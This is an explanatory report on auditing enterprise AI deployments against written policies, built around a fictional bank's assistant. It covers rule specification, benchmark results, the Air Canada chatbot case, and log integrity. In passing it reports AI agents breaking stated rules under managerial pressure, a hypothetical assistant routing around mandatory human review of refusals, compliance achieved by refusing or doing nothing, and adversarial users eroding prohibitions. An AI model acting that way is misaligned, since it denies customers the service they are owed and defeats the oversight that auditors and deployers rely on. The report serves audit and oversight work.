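# Auditing whether enterprise AI deployments follow their written policies

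## What it means for an AI deployment to follow a written policy

Few organisations that use AI train their own model. A bank or an airline usually starts with a general-purpose language model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Such a model is software that writes text and can operate other software on request. The bank or airline adapts the model to its business and writes down how the resulting system must behave. An audit against that document checks whether the system, and the staff who work around it, do what the document requires. The organisation can carry out the audit itself, and so can a regulator, a hired auditor, a researcher or a consumer group, though usually with far less information.

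The *developer* is the company that trains the model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that adapts it and puts it to use. The deployer runs a *deployment*, which consists of the model plus instructions, documents, tools, filters and staff procedures. A *written policy* states how the deployment and the people around it must act. Developers publish test results for models, but customers use deployments, which can be bad even when the model is good.

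The running example is a fictional bank. Its assistant holds 200,000 conversations a month, looks up accounts and recommends loan decisions. The bank's policy has five rules, each with a *trigger*, the circumstance in which it applies.

| Rule | Requirement | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The assistant says that it is an AI | Every conversation |
| R2 | The assistant gives no personal investment advice | The conversation turns to investments |
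| R3 | The assistant verifies identity before touching account data | The assistant is about to read or change account data |
| R4 | The assistant passes customers who mention financial hardship to a person | A customer mentions hardship |
| R5 | A person reviews every loan refusal the assistant recommends | The assistant recommends a refusal |

The sentences are short, and an auditor has to make them specific enough to check before testing anything. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test suite that includes a simulated bank, takes several paragraphs to state its version of R3 alone. The customer must correctly give two of four details (date of birth, email, phone number, address), a full name does not count, and the assistant must log the verification.

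### How a company builds a deployment, and where it can go wrong

The bank's engineers start with a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before the customer's first message. This prompt may be the only place in the software where R1, R2 and R4 appear. Someone can copy the rules incorrectly, for example by shortening "mentions financial hardship" to "asks for hardship support". The model can also receive the correct wording and fail to follow it.

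That second failure is common when the rules are long. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested models on office work in fictional companies, with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages that the models had to open and read. Code then checked that the models had taken every required action and no forbidden ones. The best of 30 model configurations passed 36.2% of trials in July 2026. That figure doesn't predict how the bank's deployment will perform, because stronger models have appeared since and five rules are easier to follow than a hundred pages. In one task, the handbook let only two named people authorise a dismissal. GPT-5.5 found the rule, looked for their authorisation and found none, but processed the dismissal anyway because a vice-president had ordered it.

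Where a rule appears in the deployment can also affect whether a model follows it. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang et al., 2026) tested 12 open models on tasks that nobody could fully complete without breaking a rule. The models broke the rule in 4.7% of runs when the user stated it and in 32.2% when it appeared in an internal document. Six of the models broke document rules in at most 6.2% of runs, while the other six did so in at least half. If a bank moves R4 from its instructions to a staff manual, compliance may therefore change very little or a great deal, depending on the model.

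Most deployments also search the company's own documents and give the model passages from them along with the customer's question. If last year's hardship leaflet is still in the collection, the assistant may repeat it. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models genuine but outdated documents on questions they could already answer. Adding one such document to each question overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. Medical questions were among the worst affected, but the effect was also substantial for online platforms' policies, which are closer to a bank's terms. Having the current leaflet in the collection as well may not help. The best of the 13 models tested in *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) noticed a contradiction between retrieved documents in 44.3% of cases.

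Tools let the assistant act, for example by looking up a balance or changing an address. A deployer can enforce some rules through these tools instead of relying on the model to follow them. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), which simulates a utility's billing line, the account tools do not work until a verification tool has confirmed the caller's details. A similar restriction would enforce most of R3, but it would not stop the model from inventing a balance or revealing too much about the verification itself. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of that test, put eleven voice agents on the card line of a fictional bank. The agents withstood one scripted attempt to bypass verification, involving a branch manager, in all 33 calls. When callers who had failed verification tried to find out which detail was wrong, the agents handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly.

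Filters are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs and outputs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tell auditors to verify both input and output filters. A filter for R2 that searches for the names of investment products will miss "at your age I'd put it all in shares" and may block a harmless explanation of a fund the customer already owns.

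R4 requires the assistant to recognise hardship, start a transfer to a person and stop handling the matter itself. Models often fail at this. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on requests that the policy routed elsewhere. Error rates ranged from 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Even when the assistant makes the transfer correctly, it helps only if someone staffs the queue it leads to.

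A deployment can break its policy even when no layer fails. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that do this while passing every individual check. Suppose the bank's software sends every recommendation marked "refuse" to a loan officer, and the assistant learns to tell weak applicants to reapply in six months instead of marking them "refuse". The routing works and the officers review every case they receive, but these applicants lose loans without the review that R5 promises.

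### The parties and their audits

The bank may have bought its assistant from a software firm that built it on a developer's model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls such a firm an "application provider", but "supplier" is safer because "provider" has a legal meaning in the EU AI Act. There it means whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, which could include the bank. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) holds the organisation that deploys an AI system responsible if the deployment breaks regulations or established norms, whoever wrote the code. It makes sense to hold the bank responsible for breaches of its written policy too, because the bank made the rules.

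Auditors classify audits by who examines whom. In a first-party audit, the bank examines itself. In a second-party audit, one side of a commercial relationship examines the other, as when the bank inspects its software supplier. In a third-party audit, the examiner is neither the deployer nor its supplier or customer.

In the legal literature, Farley and Lansang reserve "third-party" for people who investigate without the company's knowledge or approval, and call hired outsiders "external" auditors. Under the definition above, both groups carry out third-party audits. Uninvited researchers owe the company nothing but see only what a customer sees, while hired firms get inside access but have a reason to keep their client happy.

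### Rules, procedures and promises

Companies use the title "AI policy" for very different documents. R1 to R4 are *behavioural rules*, which cover what the system says or does. R5 is a *procedural rule*, which covers what people do around the system, so chatting with the assistant can't show an auditor whether the bank follows it.

Many published policies consist almost entirely of procedural rules. The workplace-learning company LTG's *AI Policy* (2026) states that "only approved AI tools may be used", which an auditor could check against a list of approved tools. It also states that staff "should strive to develop ML models that are explainable", but it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that someone had not tried. A company could comply fully with such a policy even if its chatbot gave customers false information every day.

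There are also *public promises*, the statements customers rely on. The outcome of *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, depended on one. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, applied for the reduction within the week, and did not get it.

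Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but denied liability for them. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Moffatt was awarded $812.02, including $650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

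An outsider could have found this contradiction by asking the chatbot one question and clicking one link, but finding the cause would have been harder. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the error may have come from an old document, a bad script or a model that made up the answer. The decision also does not mention any written rule for the chatbot. The bereavement page was a promise about fares. If the airline had also written "the chatbot states our fare rules correctly", the same reply would have broken a rule about the chatbot's behaviour too.

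### A definition of compliance

Whether a deployment followed a rule depends on more than the text the customer saw. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a flight-booking assistant that books the right trip and writes nothing harmful, but skips the required confirmation before payment. They therefore give each rule a test that runs on the *trace*, the full record of an interaction, including the tool calls and database changes that the customer does not see. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found that even in some runs with perfect outcome scores, agents did arithmetic without the calculator tool that the rules required.

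A deployment *complies with a rule* over a period if, in every trace where the rule's trigger occurred, the deployment did what the rule requires and nothing it forbids. It complies with the policy if it complies with every rule. For R5, the trace has to include the loan officers' records as well as the conversation.

This is an all-or-nothing standard, so an auditor also needs to measure how often the deployment breaks each rule. The *violation rate* of a rule is the share of all conversations in which the rule applied and the deployment broke it. Suppose 4,000 of the bank's 200,000 monthly conversations mention hardship and the assistant fails to hand over 400 of them. The violation rate of R4 is 0.2%, but the assistant breaks the rule in 10% of the conversations where it applies. Both figures are correct, but customers learn very little if the bank publishes only the smaller one.

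A model that usually follows each rule on its own may still fail when several apply at once. In tests by Miao and colleagues, the best model followed 83.8% of individual instructions, but followed all of its instructions in only 26.8% of its answers. A single customer message can involve several rules. For example, "I've lost my job, what's in my account, and should I sell my shares?" triggers R2, R3 and R4. Liu and colleagues compared such mixed requests with matched requests that involved one rule each. Five models erred on 2% to 4% of the single-rule requests and on 16% to 49% of the mixed ones. Liu and colleagues also put 90 mixed requests to three chatbots that American cities run for residents, and judged 44 of the answers wrong. They had chosen these requests for their difficulty, so ordinary residents may get better answers.

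Under this definition, a deployment complies with a rule even when the rule never applies. If the assistant recommends no loan refusals in a month, for example, the bank complies with R5 for that month. The absence of violations is then no evidence that anybody would have reviewed a refusal, so an honest auditor reports the number of times the trigger occurred next to the number of violations.

An assistant that answers every message with "I am an AI and I cannot help with that" keeps R1, R2 and R3, never triggers R5, and fails only R4. A system that does nothing would fully comply with a policy made up only of prohibitions. Tests have found milder cases of compliance through inaction. Lee and colleagues found that one small model often used no work tools, so part of its apparent obedience was failure to do the job. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, agents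 broke no prohibition in 91.2% of the 2,640 trials that contained one, and most of the failures in those trials came from required work left undone. It seems better to measure usefulness separately than to widen the definition of compliance to include it, unless the policy itself says what the assistant must provide.

At the bank's volume of 2.4 million conversations a year, one violation per million conversations is one every five months, and the complete log of a typical month would contain none. Under a strict standard, the deployment did not comply in the month when the violation happened. Panavas and colleagues defend that standard for single pieces of work, on the ground that a workflow with one violated control is a failed workflow. Applied to a year of the bank's conversations, it would fail nearly every deployment and human call centre. The bank or the auditor should instead set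 a tolerance for each rule before anyone looks at the results, based on the harm a violation would do. A customer who never learns that the assistant is an AI is harmed less than one whose balance is disclosed to a stranger. Mishra and colleagues likewise give their rules severity weights from 0.5 to 4.

Finally, a deployment can follow a bad policy. If the bank replaced R4 with "do not mention the hardship scheme unless the customer names it", an assistant that never mentioned the scheme to customers who hadn't named it would comply fully. An auditor who reports full compliance is not endorsing the rule, and should publish the rule beside the result.

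An assistant can follow its policy and still be unsafe. The five rules don't cover customers who talk of suicide, so an assistant could respond terribly to one without breaking any of them. It could also break R1 all day without hurting anyone. Compliance with the policy is also different from compliance with the law. R2 may be stricter than the law, so breaking it is not necessarily illegal. A loan officer may review every refusal, as R5 requires, and still approve a pattern of unlawful discrimination. The bank's legal duties, including those under the EU AI Act in Europe, apply whatever its policy says. Moffatt won under the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, and the tribunal didn't need to know what instructions Air Canada had given its chatbot.

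## Turning a policy's sentences into rules that can be checked

To check a reply against R2, which forbids "personal investment advice", an auditor has to settle when the rule applies, which part of the reply it governs and what it requires there. Liu and colleagues, who ran the tests of mixed requests described above, built their method, COPAL, on that division. They rewrite policy sentences as clauses, each with a trigger, a *scope* (the part of the reply or action that the clause governs) and an *effect*. The effect is one of six: permitting something, prohibiting it, requiring a step before it, disclosing information, withholding it, or routing the customer elsewhere.

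Policy sentences usually leave some of this out. "Do not give medical advice", one of Liu and colleagues' examples, does not state its trigger. R2 and R4 have similar holes, and one way of filling them looks like this:

| Clause | Trigger | Scope | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2, prohibition | The customer asks about investments | Recommendations to buy, sell or hold that fit this customer's circumstances | Prohibit |
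| R2, implied permission | The customer asks about investments | General explanations of how a product works | Permit |
| R4 | The customer says they are struggling to pay, in whatever words | Everything the assistant does about the payment problem from then on | Route to a person |

The permission in the middle row is an inference, because the bank never wrote it down. Liu and colleagues discard any obligation that the source text does not support. An auditor should be similarly strict and ask the bank to confirm the row before testing.

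R3 fits the scheme easily because it requires a step before account access. R1 fits less well because statements of AI identity were among the few obligations that Liu and colleagues found outside their main categories. R5 is a procedural rule, so it falls outside the scheme.

### Handling contracts

A clause still has to be turned into a test. For each test request, Liu and colleagues write a *handling contract*, which lists what the reply must include and avoid. They finalize the contract before anyone scores a reply.

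Suppose a customer writes, "What does your cautious fund invest in, and should I move my savings out of it?" Under R2, the reply must describe the fund but must not recommend moving the savings or leaving them there. An assistant that refuses the whole message fails, because the policy permits the first question. For R4, the request might be "I can't make this month's loan payment, how do I skip one?" The reply must start a transfer to a person and must not arrange the skipped payment. An assistant that announces a transfer but then continues to handle the request also fails.

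The scoring is simple. For a request q, let Must(q) be the required items, Avoid(q) the forbidden ones and Did(q) what the reply actually did. Then

error(q) = 1 if Must(q) ⊈ Did(q) or Avoid(q) ∩ Did(q) ≠ ∅, and 0 otherwise.

A reply is wrong if it lacks anything required or contains anything forbidden. The error rate over a set Q of requests is the fraction that get a wrong reply, (1/|Q|) Σ error(q), where error(q) is 1 if the reply to q is wrong and 0 otherwise. A reply with one item wrong out of three counts the same as one with all three wrong.

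Writing the contract can expose gaps in the policy. The customer from the previous section has lost a job, wants a balance and asks whether to sell some shares. The assistant must start a transfer, must not advise on the shares, and must not give a balance before an identity check. All five rules allow it either to verify the customer and read out the balance before the transfer, or to hand everything over at once. The bank has to choose one order or accept both. If the auditor chooses one without saying so, the audit measures compliance with the auditor's policy instead of the bank's.

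Contracts also make scoring more reliable. Liu and colleagues had people label 200 replies, then had a model judge whether each one was wrong. The model agreed with the people on 80.5% of replies when it had the contract, and on 56.5% when it had the company's full policy and had to work out the right answer itself.

### What a program can check

A program can check some rules without a judge. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) checked incident-response plans that language models had drafted for a security team in the financial sector. Its program tests whether a mandatory action is present, whether a required step comes before another, and whether an action that needs approval has it. Across 200 real incidents, it removed 466 unapproved actions. The incidents never triggered the rules on mandatory actions and ordering, so the result supports only the approval check.

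R3 is an ordering rule that requires a successful identity check before the first access to account data in every trace. R5 is an approval rule, and a program can confirm that each refusal has a loan officer's name and a time beside it, but not that the officer read the file. R1 is nearly as easy to check, though a search for "AI" would miss an assistant that introduces itself as "a computer program".

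R2 and R4 need judgement, because customers and assistants can express advice or hardship in too many ways to list. Many legal duties mix both kinds of check. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns American regulations into 53 "rule cards". Each card sets out a legal duty, when it applies, the behaviour it requires and the evidence a trace should contain. One card covers banks that require written confirmation after a customer reports a payment error orally. The bank must tell the customer about this requirement and give the address where the confirmation should be sent. In the test, this notice must come before the customer confirms the draft dispute, but no exact wording is required.

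Yu and colleagues ran seven models on 120 customer-service tasks. They used programs to check the order of actions and permissions, and a model to judge wording. In 466 of the 840 runs, the assistant reached the right result but broke a process rule. The judge caught 329 of these that the programs missed, and the programs caught 38 that the judge missed. If the judge was right, an auditor who relied only on programs would have missed about 70% of the 466.

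Using a language model to translate a whole policy into code works best when the rules are narrow and formal. In *Prose2Policy (P2P)*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) translated written rules about who may access what, and 95.3% of the policies their system accepted produced code that compiled. Compiling shows only that the code is well formed. The system also writes its own tests, so it could repeat a misreading of a sentence in both the code and the test. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which describes a similar translator for policy documents, warns that ambiguous or context-dependent language can produce incomplete or incorrect rules.

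Finally, some sentences, such as "Use AI responsibly," can't be tested because no evidence could show a violation. To identify them, the auditor can ask the bank to describe a trace that would violate the sentence. If the bank can't, the auditor should list the sentence as untestable and exclude it from any compliance percentage, where it would automatically count as compliant.

Auditors should distinguish such sentences from rules that only lack the evidence needed to check them. In *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) excluded rules such as "The assistant can provide medical advice if authorized by a physician", because a conversation doesn't show whether a physician gave permission. The clinic's records might show this, just as the bank's loan files might contain the evidence needed for R5.

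### Testing rules one at a time and together

Most earlier tests checked one rule at a time. Varshney and colleagues generated 300 policies for invented deployments in 30 industries and kept 1,100 prohibitions that could be checked from the conversation alone. When a user plainly asked for something prohibited, six models clearly broke the rule in 0.2% to 3.9% of replies. Without the policy in their instructions, they did so in 9.6% to 19.0%, so their general safety training was a poor substitute for the written rule.

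The results changed when another model played a persistent user who adapted to the replies over several turns. The share of rules broken then ranged from 25% to 84%. This measure is harsh because a rule counted as broken if any of five attempts succeeded, and the models are now old. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with 5,920 requests in eight industry scenarios. Seven models handled more than 95% of legitimate requests correctly but refused only 13% to 40% of prohibited requests designed to get past them.

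A figure for compliance with R2 therefore means little unless the auditor also reports how the test customers asked. The figure also depends on whether the test includes things the assistant should do. Varshney and colleagues scored only prohibitions, so a chatbot that refused everything would have had a perfect record. Choi and colleagues added legitimate requests, and a handling contract goes further by requiring a single reply to do what the policy requires and avoid what it prohibits.

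Customers also ask questions that involve several policies at once. Liu and colleagues labelled 1,000 exchanges from one company's deployed chatbots and found that 47.6% involved more than one policy. The chatbots erred in 29.0% of these exchanges, compared with 9.4% of those that involved a single policy. The multi-policy exchanges accounted for 79.3% of all errors. Another company's customers may mix their requests less, but an auditor who tests only one rule at a time could easily miss most of the failures.

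To study this under controlled conditions, Liu and colleagues generated 30 companies with 882 rules between them. Testing every combination of rules would have been hopeless, and most combinations would never arise in one conversation. They therefore kept combinations that could plausibly meet in a single request and that interacted in one of four ways:

- The assistant may answer one part of the request but not another.
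- It must complete a step before answering.
- It may reveal some details of a record and must withhold others.
- It must stop and transfer the customer.

From these they produced 900 requests, 30 for each company, and gave them to nine models with the relevant company's policy in their instructions. The models erred on an average of 33.1% of the requests, with error rates ranging from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Five of the models also received the matched single-rule requests mentioned earlier, and they erred on only 2.4% to 4.2% of those.

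The models struggled when following one rule changed what another allowed. Seven of the nine did worst when they had to complete a step before answering, and they often answered first. At the bank, that would mean reading out a balance before checking the customer's identity. The number of rules alone doesn't explain the gap, because the error rate was 1.3% when a request involved several rules that did not affect one another. Length doesn't explain it either, because the longest quarter of the mixed requests produced about as many errors as the shortest.

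Liu and colleagues designed the requests to tempt a model into satisfying one rule and missing another, so the 33.1% is not an estimate of how often customers get bad answers. In a smaller comparison with two models, requests that a model wrote from the raw policies produced errors 4.0% of the time, compared with 31.9% for requests from the full method. The invented companies also had no account systems, tools or back offices, so the test can't show whether a software lock would have enforced R3 or whether anyone staffed the queue for R4. But using invented companies does allow a clean comparison between single and mixed requests, which real traffic does not.

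Automatic scoring adds further uncertainty. The judge missed 30.4% of the errors that people had found in the sample of 200 replies, which suggests that the true rates are higher. On another sample, switching to a different judge model raised the measured error rate from 32.6% to 69.7%. The ranking of the tested models changed much less, so comparisons between them are more reliable than any single error rate.

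### When the policy itself is unclear

Flaws in a policy's wording can cause disputes over whether a model followed it. The best evidence comes from the long specifications that developers publish for their models, especially OpenAI's Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the test suite OpenAI uses to check its own models against this document. People outside OpenAI have tested both the models and the document itself.

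*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) had three models judge 5,000 replies to difficult requests against the full specification. One judge flagged 48.1% of the replies as problematic or unclear, and another flagged 35.5%. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a user asked how a bank's loan-underwriting algorithm worked, and the reply gave a simplified educational example. One judge passed the reply, but another called it financial advice without the necessary disclaimer, a disagreement that R2 would also cause.

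Broad wording makes this worse. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five models judged whether real chatbot replies followed 56 rules from the published principles for Anthropic's Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the cases. Telling the models how to read a rule, for instance narrowly or broadly, usually reduced disagreement on the five worst rules tested.

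Another remedy is to write more detailed definitions. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) replaced one-paragraph definitions of harmful content with documents full of rulings on borderline cases. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. Disagreement between models fell by a factor of up to 57. When models from different companies disagree, Berlin and Swanda treat this as a sign that the definition is incomplete and add a ruling instead of taking a vote.

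The bank could do this cheaply by giving R2 and a few hundred old conversations to models from several developers, then writing a ruling wherever the models disagree. For example, a ruling might be that comparing two funds' fees is not advice, but calling one fund a better fit for the customer is. These rulings are policy decisions, so the bank should make them, and the auditor should see them before testing starts. Agreement doesn't prove that a ruling is sensible, since every judge can apply a bad definition in the same way. Long definitions also suit models better than people. Three people given the full definition of non-violent crime were not unanimous on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models.

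Rules can also contradict each other. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) splits the August 2026 version of the Model Spec into 405 rules, each with a condition and a required behaviour. It counts two rules as inconsistent if they have equal authority and some realistic situation triggers both but no reply can satisfy both. A model proposed 13 such pairs, and two human reviewers confirmed five. In one of the five, a developer's software asks only for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand". One rule requires the assistant to translate without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises.

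Zhang and colleagues looked for such faults indirectly, by finding requests on which models behaved differently. Xie and colleagues object that these differences can come from the models' training, and that a real contradiction stays hidden if all the models resolve it the same way. Reading the text avoids both problems. It is also easy for a short policy. The bank's five rules make only ten pairs, which a person can check in an afternoon, whereas 405 rules make more than 80,000.

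If an auditor finds a contradiction, the affected conversations are evidence about the bank's policy rather than its assistant. The same is true when a rule's wording is perverse. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against a Model Spec statement on preventing imminent harm. The statement asked for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges failed replies that explained how to perform CPR. The paper attributed the low scores to the statement's wording. An auditor should report such cases separately, as defects in the rule.

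### The incentive to write vague policies

If auditors hold companies to their own words, a company can improve its results by writing less. Suppose a bank replaces R4 with "the assistant treats customers in difficulty with care." Failure becomes almost impossible to prove, and the bank will look better than one that keeps the original R4 and may have to publish a 10% violation rate among customers who mention hardship, even if the second bank treats those customers better. A company with no policy can't fail this kind of audit. *SpecEval*, for example, examined models from six developers but could test only three developers against their own specifications, because the other three had none.

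Some evidence suggests that coarse policy text hides real differences between replies. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All five OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges passed every reply, which shows that the text could not separate a good reply from a poor one. Companies may obviously be tempted to make their policies vaguer to pass an audit, but this result doesn't show that any has done so.

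Companies need not write all the rules themselves. A regulator, an industry body or a consumer group can set minimum content, for example by requiring every bank's policy to state when the assistant must transfer a customer and how quickly. Yu and colleagues' rule cards show that outsiders can derive such content from existing law without seeing a company's policy. But software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed the translation from law to test, and Yu and colleagues do not present a pass as proof of legal compliance.

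Law has other tools for vague text, as He and colleagues point out. American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to guide behaviour, and agencies turn broad statutes into detailed regulations. An auditor can borrow the first idea by refusing to give a verdict on an untestable rule and reporting how many of the policy's rules were testable. If a bank's policy contained one clear rule and nine slogans, the report would show that only one of the ten could be tested.

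These measures deal with vague rules better than with weak ones. The rule "The assistant transfers customers who use the words 'financial hardship'" is testable, but it would miss most of the people R4 is meant to help. Only minimum content set from outside can exclude such a rule, and that content has to be well written. Demanding precision everywhere also has a drawback, because broad standards can cover situations that nobody foresaw. The bank could reasonably keep a general duty of care towards customers in difficulty, provided that it adds to R4 and does not replace it.

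## What the logs record, and whether an auditor can trust and read them

A precise rule helps an auditor only if somebody kept the evidence needed to check whether it was followed. For the bank's assistant, most of that evidence is in logs that the bank's own software writes. A useful log of one conversation contains at least the following.

| Item | What the log should contain | What it is for |
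|---|---|---|
| Messages | Everything the customer and the assistant wrote, with times | R1, R2 and R4 |
| Versions | The model, system prompt and policy in force | Knowing which software and rules applied that day |
| Retrieved documents | Each passage the model received | Tracing a wrong answer to an old leaflet |
| Tool calls | The tool, the details sent to it, its result and the time | R3 |
| Filter decisions | The original text and what the filter did to it | Knowing what the customer actually saw |
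| Handovers | When the transfer began and who accepted it | R4 |
| Staff decisions | The loan officer, the file opened and the decision | R5 |

The filter entries can change an auditor's verdict. If the model recommended a fund and a filter replaced the reply before the customer saw it, the deployment followed R2, even though the model's raw output violated it. The version entries depend on the company keeping good records outside the logs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell auditors to check that a company keeps its prompts under version control and collects and reviews logs of its use of outside AI services.

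### Why R3 needs the full trace

Suppose a customer asks for a balance and the following happens.

| Time | Event | Visible to the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:03 | The customer asks for the balance | Yes |
| 10:02:05 | The assistant opens the account | No |
| 10:02:08 | The assistant asks for identity details | Yes |
| 10:02:29 | The customer gives them | Yes |
| 10:02:31 | The verification tool confirms them | No |
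| 10:02:34 | The assistant states the balance | Yes |

The assistant broke R3 at 10:02:05, but the transcript doesn't show this, because it would be identical if the assistant had waited until 10:02:32 to open the account. Transcripts often don't show whether an assistant followed rules about tools. Mishra and colleagues checked 16 of their flight-booking assistant's 20 rules by running programs on the full trace.

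An auditor also needs the details of each call. If the log records only "account opened", the auditor can't tell whether the assistant verified one customer and opened another's account. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the minimum log fields in a draft internet standard for agents include the action an agent requested but omit details such as the recipient of an email.

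How far an auditor can trust an entry also depends on which system wrote it. In a case Zhao invents, an agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues permissions had no permission on file. Zhao counts the email as a violation. Likewise, "customer verified" is weak evidence when the assistant wrote it, much weaker than the same entry from the verification tool.

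### Checking that nothing is missing

Before reading any entries, the auditor needs to know whether the log is complete. Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim such as "the assistant always follows R3": contradicted, supported or undecidable. One authentic record of a violation contradicts the claim, even if half the log is missing. A log without violations supports it only if other evidence shows that the log captured every relevant action. R4 needs extra care because the assistant breaks it by not making a transfer, so a transfer missing from the log looks the same as a violation.

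Even a small gap in the log can make the violation rate very uncertain. Suppose the bank's log contains 196,000 of the month's 200,000 conversations, and the auditor finds 400 failures among the 4,000 logged conversations that mention hardship. The violation rate among those conversations appears to be 10%. If all 4,000 missing conversations also mentioned hardship, the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. That is an extreme case, but gaps are often not random. Software that saves a conversation when the customer closes the chat might lose the ones that end in a transfer, which are the ones R4 covers.

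To find gaps, the auditor compares the log with counts that the assistant's software did not produce:

- The developer's invoices show how much the bank used the model.
- Network records show how many chats reached the bank's servers.
- The core banking system has its own record of every account opened, which the auditor can match against the assistant's log in both directions.
- A customer's complaint gives a date and time at which a conversation should exist.

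A complaint about a conversation that isn't in the log proves the log is incomplete, but complaints are too few to prove that nothing is missing. The other counts will rarely match exactly, because staff run tests, software retries failed requests and one conversation can involve many calls to the model. The bank should have a chance to explain the difference. In Zhao's case, the agent's log contained three emails and the mail system's log contained four. A person might have sent the fourth from the same account, so Zhao calls that email undecidable and names the record that would settle it.

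Real logs have gaps of this kind. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks, the software that runs an AI agent, passes its messages to the model and carries out its tool calls. It found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. One framework, SWE-agent, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the resulting logs looked complete.

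Comparing a log with a separate record detects alterations more reliably than reading the log carefully. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and asked readers to identify the altered ones. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the clean ones. People voting in groups of three flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the clean ones. On another set of runs, the researchers kept a separate ledger of everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, and compared it with the log mechanically. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean logs. The runs were short coding tasks, so a bank may see different rates, but it could use the same method.

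### Hash chains and signed timestamps

Even a complete log can change before the auditor sees it. The usual protection is a *hash*, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single digit of the data produces a different hash. In a *hash chain*, each log entry also includes the hash of the entry before it. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the idea goes back to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, the hash of entry n is

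hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁, n, cₙ),

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and cₙ is the content of the entry. Here is a chain for the conversation above, with invented four-character hashes in place of the real ones, which have 64 characters.

| n | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account opened | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Identity confirmed | a41f | 7c02 |
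| 3 | Balance sent | 7c02 | e9b8 |

Suppose someone at the bank swaps the first two events so that the assistant seems to have followed R3. The hash of entry 1 becomes, say, 55d0, but entry 2 still contains a41f. A program that recalculates the chain finds the mismatch. Deleting entry 1 would also break the chain.

A person who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every later hash. The new chain is consistent but ends in a different hash, say 1b6e, so anyone who already holds e9b8 can tell that the log has changed. The bank should send its latest hash to an outside party every night. If that party is a time-stamping service, it adds the time and a digital signature, so the bank can't invent a whole month's chain just before the audit. The bank should also send the number of entries. As *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain,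 so someone could otherwise cut off the end unnoticed.

None of this reveals an event that the software never logged. Suppose the assistant opened the account at 10:02:05 without logging it, then opened it again after the identity check and logged that. The chain would contain an identity check, an account opening and a balance, in the right order and with correct hashes. A bank that had followed R3 would have produced the same chain. Zhao gives a simple proof that if the same records fit both a history in which a claim is true and one in which it is false, no reliable method can determine from those records alone whether the claim is true.

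Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's logs, then made the agent's software write false entries. The software left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14, and the chain passed verification in all 28. Some designers acknowledge this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal. An auditor therefore can't take a vendor's claim of "tamper-proof logs" to mean that the logs are complete or accurate.

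### Who holds the logs, and for how long

Several companies may hold parts of the evidence. The developer can see what the bank's software sent to the model and what the model returned, including any request to open an account. A cloud host may have network and storage records. Only the bank or its software supplier is likely to know which loan officer opened a file.

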